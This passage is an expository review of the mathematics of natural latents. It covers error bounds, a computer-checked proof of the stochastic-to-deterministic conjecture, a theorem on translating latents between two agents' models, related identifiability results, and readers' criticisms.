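Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen discovered the flaw in October 2025. They had set out to improve the bound and found the error after about 20 hours of work (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). In their own counterexamples, which Lorell helped strengthen, the ratio is also unbounded. None of these examples refutes the conjecture. For the gilded coins, Λ is already a function of X1, and its deterministic errors are just as small as its stochastic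 ones.

### Changing the measure of error

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired the resampling step by measuring errors differently. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖(P+Q)/2) + ½ D(Q‖(P+Q)/2)

Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument from successive distances works without an approximation. After resampling, one redundancy error is zero, and each of the other two errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

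The repair has a drawback because Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit. For a channel that is certain to work, a constant latent leaves a million bits of dependence unexplained, but its mediation error under this measure is only 1 bit. Such errors can't simply replace the ones in Theorem 1. Lorell called the measure "somewhat ad-hoc" and was unsure whether to adopt it.

### Evidence from small examples

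Harwood and Gillen returned to the original errors and tried to prove the conjecture themselves. Three deterministic latents are available for any pair of observables: a constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2. Each has only one nonzero error, so the best of them has a total error of

min{I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)}

If this never exceeded a fixed multiple of the best stochastic total, the conjecture would follow. But a comment under their post gives a counterexample, two strings that share their first half and are otherwise independent. In the simplest case, the mint's fair coins with matching letters, all three quantities are 1 bit, although the letter is an exact natural latent. A general proof therefore has to find latents that lie between a constant and a full copy. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* also proves that every function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most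 H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2), which helps only when those entropies are small.

For a fair bit and a noisy copy of it, Harwood and Gillen found that the best deterministic latent is always a constant or a full copy. If the copy is wrong 11% of the time, either choice has a total error of 0.50 bits. A stochastic latent Λ does better if it is a bit that matches the observables 95% of the time when they agree and is a fair toss when they differ. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and each of the two redundancy errors is 0.10 bits, for a total of 0.275 bits. The deterministic total is 1.82 times as large, which matches the worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found. Their searches over observables with three values each reached about 1.79. They came close to proving the bound for two fair bits, but didn't rule out a better stochastic latent far from the one they identified.

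### A computer-checked proof

In July 2026, the LessWrong series on Gaussian latents still treated the general conjecture as open and claimed to settle only the Gaussian case. On 11 August, Lorell announced a proof for all pairs of observables that take finitely many values, and *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to it.

He produced the proof with the help of language models in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. The proof establishes the inequality above for total errors, with C = 1771. There is no readable version. A reader who had already written his own formal statement of the conjecture reported that the proof also establishes his version. This makes it less likely that the proof establishes something subtly different from what Lorell intended.

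Contributors have since reported reducing the constant to 96 and finding an example that rules out any constant below 1.948. With a constant of 96, the theorem is too weak to be useful for most of the examples so far. Wyner's hidden bit for the mint's slightly noisy letters has a total error of 0.04 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below about 4 bits. But a constant latent already has an error of 0.955 bits, and a copy of the first letter has 0.045. The theorem is more informative when the observables share much information and the stochastic errors are very small.

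The theorem can't be strengthened to guarantee that Γ explains at least as much of the dependence as Λ does while increasing redundancy error by at most a bounded factor. Take the bit and its noisy copy again, and let Λ reveal X1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise stay blank. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant explains slightly less of the dependence than Λ, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times that of Λ. This factor grows as the probability of revealing X1 shrinks. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares total errors, because Λ and a constant both have a total error of 0.5 bits.

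This result matters more to the question of novelty than the size of its constant suggests. Without it, the September 2025 theorem might apply only to a special class of natural latents. With it, if a stochastic natural latent exists with a total error of ε, there is also a deterministic latent Γ about which any exact mediator leaves at most Cε bits of uncertainty. The guarantee doesn't cover the original latent, because Γ may lose some of its finer details, as rounding a bias loses the later decimals.

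The closest older results cover exact natural latents and individual strings, and they don't include this step. Lorell's result is therefore more likely to be new than the error bound in Theorem 1.

### Whether a natural latent exists and how to find it

Like Theorem 1, Lorell's result doesn't guarantee that a good natural latent exists, because its bound is useful only if some stochastic latent already has small errors. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another bounty for the stronger conjecture that there is always an approximate redund that nearly determines all the others. The August 2026 proof doesn't establish this.

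If the joint distribution is known and the observables have few values, an exhaustive search can find the best deterministic latent, since each function of the observables corresponds to a way of grouping their joint outcomes. Two observables with three values each have nine joint outcomes and 21,147 groupings. With four values each, there are more than ten billion groupings. Numerical searches for stochastic latents avoid this enumeration, but Harwood and Gillen report that theirs often got stuck on latents that no small change could improve, and that this quickly worsened as the number of values increased.

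A poor result from resampling doesn't prove that no good latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell resample by drawing a new version of each observable given the other. This always produces a candidate latent without a search, and they describe it as competitive with the best available latent. But for the gilded coins, its redundancy error is at least ten times the total error of a copy of X1, and the ratio has no upper limit.

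A data set may also contain the latent as one of its variables. Wentworth and Lorell propose looking for sets of three variables in which any two are nearly independent given the third. Each variable is then an approximate stochastic natural latent for the other two, as the third thermometer's reading was. That still leaves the problem of finding the deterministic latent the three share, and the August 2026 proof gives no practical method for constructing it.

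## Translation between two agents' models

Theorem 1 has close precedents, but Theorem 2 of Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper is more likely to be new. In its setting, Alice and Bob make the same predictions but use different latents to account for the dependence between X1 and X2. The theorem states when Alice can be sure, before she sees Bob's model, that the value of his latent will determine the value of hers.

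### The theorem and its converse

Let Λ_A be Alice's latent and Λ_B Bob's. The theorem has three premises:

P_A[X1,X2] = P_B[X1,X2]

I(X1;X2|Λ_A) = 0

I(X1;X2|Λ_B) = 0

The first premise is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and the other two are that Alice's latent Λ_A and Bob's latent Λ_B are mediators. Under these premises, Λ_A is natural if and only if it is a function of Λ_B for every Λ_B that Bob could have.

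If Λ_A is natural, then any mediator determines it (Theorem 1). Wentworth and Lorell prove the converse by considering two latents that Bob could choose. X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, so Bob may use it, and Alice's guarantee then requires Λ_A to be a function of X1. Bob may also use X2, so Λ_A must also be a function of X2. Λ_A therefore satisfies redundancy, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

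The mint's bent coins show how the guarantee can fail. Alice explains the tosses by the kind of pair, which is her latent. Bob believes there is only one kind and that the second coin copies the first 82% of the time. He makes exactly the same predictions as Alice, but his latent is the first toss, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

Suppose Alice's latent is only approximately redundant, with errors r1 = H(Λ_A|X1) and r2 = H(Λ_A|X2). If Bob chooses X1 as his latent, he has an exact mediator that leaves r1 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. If he chooses X2, it leaves r2. By Theorem 1, no exact mediator leaves more than r1 + r2. The worst exact mediator therefore leaves between max(r1, r2) and r1 + r2 bits, so Alice can calculate the worst case from her own model to within a factor of two.

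Readers of the forum copy found two gaps in the diagram that Wentworth and Lorell use to state the theorem, although the text is correct. First, the diagram omits the condition that the guarantee must cover every mediator Bob might choose. Without that condition, the converse is false. For example, if Alice and Bob both explain the bent coins by the kind of pair, and mean the same physical fact by it, each latent determines the other but neither is natural. Second, the diagram omits the premise that Alice's latent is a mediator. This premise is needed because every latent determines a constant, and a constant is usually not a mediator.

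The proof uses this last premise only in its final step, to turn a redund into a natural latent. Without the premise, the same argument shows that every mediator determines Λ_A if and only if Λ_A is a redund. This version is closer to older work, because exact redunds are the functions of Gács and Körner's common part. The common part therefore contains everything that all mediators determine. Yu and Tan already used one direction of this in their example, and the other can be proved in one sentence, but the information theorists didn't have Alice's reason for wanting the result.

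### More than two observables

The converse predates the 2025 paper. It appeared briefly in the December 2023 post, and in October 2024 *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* built an argument around it. In that argument, two agents, Alice and Bob, study the same spreadsheet and make the same predictions about its n columns. Any latent must make all the columns independent, so for n above two, Bob can't normally use a single column as his latent, but he can use any n − 1 of them. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of every set of n − 1 columns, which is a deterministic version of leave-one-out redundancy.

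The 2025 definition is stricter, requiring each observable alone to determine the latent. With three or more observables, the guarantee doesn't need this. Suppose the mint makes coins in threes and draws three random letters, a, b and c. It stamps a and b on the first coin, b and c on the second, and c and a on the third. Each letter appears on two coins, so any mediator, which must make the coins independent, has to determine all three letters. But each coin leaves out one letter, so the three letters together aren't a natural latent by the 2025 definition. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which covers only two observables, but it limits the claim that natural latents are the only ones with guaranteed translations.

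### What Alice has to assume

The most demanding premise is that the two agents make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive into future theories, and they mention that general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. But scientists usually adopt a new theory because its predictions differ from the old one's. Even in that limit the two theories agree only approximately, and the broken-channel example shows that approximate agreement may not be enough.

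A reader of the 2025 paper hoped for a result showing that a machine much cleverer than people must contain approximate versions of their concepts for any part of the world it predicts only slightly better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell replied that a "Solomonoff version" of the theorems can tolerate this kind of disagreement. In that version, each agent starts from a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and favours those with shorter programs. According to a reply under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, the divergence between the two agents' priors, in bits, adds to the error. An extra 50 bits would hardly matter for a latent that contains a million bits, but would make the bound useless for a latent such as a temperature.

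Another commenter there objected that two agents almost never see the same data. If one learns from spreadsheets A and AB and the other from B and AB, the first may have concepts with no counterpart in the second. The reply accepts that the model is a toy in this respect. The model does allow for a milder difference, however. A reply under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that Alice and Bob can learn from different sources and disagree about much of the world, provided they make the same predictions about X1 and X2. Those predictions don't have to be right, since the premises concern only what each agent believes.

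Alice and Bob must also divide the world into observables in the same way. In the example of the fair coins with matching letters, if X1 is the first coin's letter and toss and X2 is the second's, the shared letter is an exact natural latent. If X1 is the pair of letters and X2 the pair of tosses, the observables are independent and the only exact natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division, and usually imagine observables far apart in space or time. This assumption is plausible for chunks of gas, but the theorem gives no way to choose a division.

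Bob's model may not contain a mediator. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (johnswentworth, habryka and Lorell, 2023), habryka raises the possibility that a model could be just an enormous lookup table, and Wentworth agrees that the mathematics doesn't rule this out. Wentworth says he has separate reasons to expect useful models to contain mediators. One possible reason, from the 2025 paper, is that a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel to predict some observables from others will tend to store only what the prediction needs.

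The objection is weaker if the table makes predictions. When the table takes a value of X1 and returns probabilities for X2, those probabilities are the minimal sufficient statistic of X1 and therefore a mediator, so Alice can recover her natural latent from them. However, learning about the table's output this way doesn't show her how the table produces it.

The last premise is easy to miss. H(Λ_A|Λ_B) refers to a joint distribution of both latents, which neither Alice's model nor Bob's contains. When a reader asked about this under the December 2023 post, someone replied, "Whose distribution is it?" and suggested that one agent might be reasoning about both latents, but admitted that this was still "a bit fishy conceptually". The deterministic form of redundancy removes most of the difficulty. If Λ_A is a function of X1, Bob's model already determines its joint distribution with Λ_B. If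 Λ_A is only approximately such a function, the bound still holds for every joint distribution consistent with both models, because each error term involves only one of the latents.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it could still be hopelessly complicated. In the exact case, Alice can translate simply if Bob's model can generate observations. She takes a value of Bob's latent, uses his model to generate an example of X1 given that value, and computes her latent from the example. Every such example gives the same value of her latent. She still has to know which part of Bob's model is the mediator, and finding it may be the hardest step if the model is a neural network.

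### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the distribution of the observables determines its hidden parts, usually up to a change of labels. A comment under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* recommends the literature on identifiability. None of the five references in the September 2025 paper is from that literature.

The classic result comes from Joseph Kruskal's work on three-way tables in 1977. In 2009 Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes applied it to many models with hidden variables. Suppose a latent with r possible values makes three observables independent, and the observables have k1, k2 and k3 possible values. For almost every choice of the probabilities, the model is identifiable up to labels if

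min(r,k1) + min(r,k2) + min(r,k3) ≥ 2r + 2

Suppose the mint makes its bent coins in threes. Then r and all the k's are 2, and both sides equal 6. Anyone who explains the tosses with a two-valued latent must infer the same two kinds of coin, with the same biases and proportions. This uniqueness fails for pairs of coins, because the first toss and the kind of pair are both two-valued mediators.

Kruskal's theorem is a uniqueness theorem about latents, 46 years older than natural latents, and it works where Theorem 2 is little help. A single toss leaves almost half a bit of uncertainty about the kind of coin, so the kind is a poor natural latent. But Kruskal's theorem restricts Bob much more than Theorem 2 does, because it requires his latent to have only two values. If he could use four, he could choose a record of the first two tosses. Given that record, all three tosses are independent,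 but 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the kind remain.

Identifiability guarantees that Alice and Bob have the same model, while Theorem 2 guarantees that their latents match on each occasion. Suppose both have a latent for the kind of coin, and the two latents are independent given the tosses. Their models are identical, yet the latents disagree about 5% of the time, and knowing one leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the other. This difference disappears if the observations determine the latent, because two people with the same model must then infer the same value.

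Researchers in machine learning have proved results that are closer to Alice's problem. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma studied networks that turn an input x and a possible output y into lists of numbers f(x) and g(y), and make the probability of y proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y))

If two such networks make identical predictions and have lists of the same length, and the inputs and outputs are varied enough, then each network's f is a linear transformation of the other's. This is a stronger translation than Theorem 2 provides, since a linear map is easy to find and use. But it requires Bob's network to have the same form as Alice's, whereas Theorem 2 holds for any mediator he uses.

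Another 2021 paper, by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, considers two views of one object, such as a photograph and an altered copy, which share some "content" but can differ in "style". The paper assumes that a smooth, reversible process generates each view from its content and style, and that every feature of style sometimes changes between the views. Under these assumptions, a smooth encoder that gives both views the same output, and makes that output as informative as possible, recovers the content up to a reversible transformation. Either view determines the content, so the content is a redund, and the theorem resembles the fact that the common part is the largest redund. The theorem allows the styles of the two views to be correlated, so it doesn't require the content to mediate between them. But it applies to encoders trained for this purpose, and Bob's latent might not come from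 such an encoder.

This literature has the same problem with approximation. In 2025, Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues studied the same family of networks as Roeder, Metz and Kingma, which includes common language models. They proved that two networks' internal representations can be dissimilar even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is small, and they defined another distance for which closeness does imply similarity. Wentworth and Lorell had found the same problem with their broken channel in 2024. Both lines of work now have a clean theorem for identical predictions but need something other than Kullback–Leibler divergence when predictions differ.

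Of these uniqueness theorems, only Theorem 2 guarantees that Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's no matter which mediator Bob uses. It can guarantee this because it requires Alice's latent to meet strong conditions.

### What readers made of it

A former scientist commented under the December 2023 post that the existence and near-uniqueness of natural latents felt "blindingly obvious", since scientists use such quantities all the time. But the commenter had never seen a proof of the sense in which they are unique, and was glad to have one. This is weak evidence of novelty, because Gács and Körner's common part had already supplied a largest exact redund, unique up to labels, in 1973. It does suggest that the earlier result hadn't reached people who would have found it useful.

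A reviewer for LessWrong's annual selection of lasting posts said the post deserved to be remembered as a classic. The reviewer praised it for attempting a difficult group of problems and for its new way of manipulating independences with diagrams, though Kenig's work contains a close precedent for the most important diagram rule. The reviewer left open whether the attempt succeeds. Another reviewer scored the post lower, finding the idea pleasant to think with but not very valuable so far, and suspected they would have learned the same lessons from ordinary Bayesian networks.

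Other readers doubted that the theory has any application. Domenic, who commented on the 2023 dialogue between johnswentworth and colleagues, had trouble connecting the work to "anything real" and wanted to see it identify the concepts that an actual language model uses. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes something like this. If a researcher finds a set of activations in a network that mediates between two parts of the data, those activations must encode a person's natural latent for those parts. The post also suggests that a machine could use natural latents to learn which things human values are about. But when a reader of the 2025 paper asked how the theory would lead to applications, the reply was that anyone applying it directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused". The paper's team wants a much more complete theory of agents first.

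Two more objections concern which concepts the theory picks out. One commenter noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, and such things fail the redundancy test. Another argued that most latents are irrelevant to any given agent, and that natural latents don't single out the ones that matter. The reply was that latents spread over more of space and time are more likely to matter. For example, the common features of cats are present wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome is confined to its own cells. The commenter answered that cats' common features may not be what matters most about them.

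Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the best-known criticism of Wentworth's mathematics in March 2023, nine months before natural latents had a name. He called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". His main target was a theorem about the information that survives when someone repeatedly resamples an infinite collection of variables. He objected that the theorem did not cover finite collections, although the world contains only finitely many windows from which to learn the concept of a window. Theorems 1 and 2 do not have this limitation, since they need only two observables and have explicit error bounds. Soares's review helps to explain why Wentworth and Lorell put so much emphasis on approximation, but it does not assess natural latents themselves.

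Later work on the theory by others has been mainly mathematical. Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches, the Gaussian series and the work on Lorell's constant all concern how small the errors can be or how the two forms of redundancy are related. None of them tests Theorem 2 on a pair of trained models. A commenter under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* had suggested an experiment of this kind, training two systems on the same prediction task and trying to match up their internal structure.
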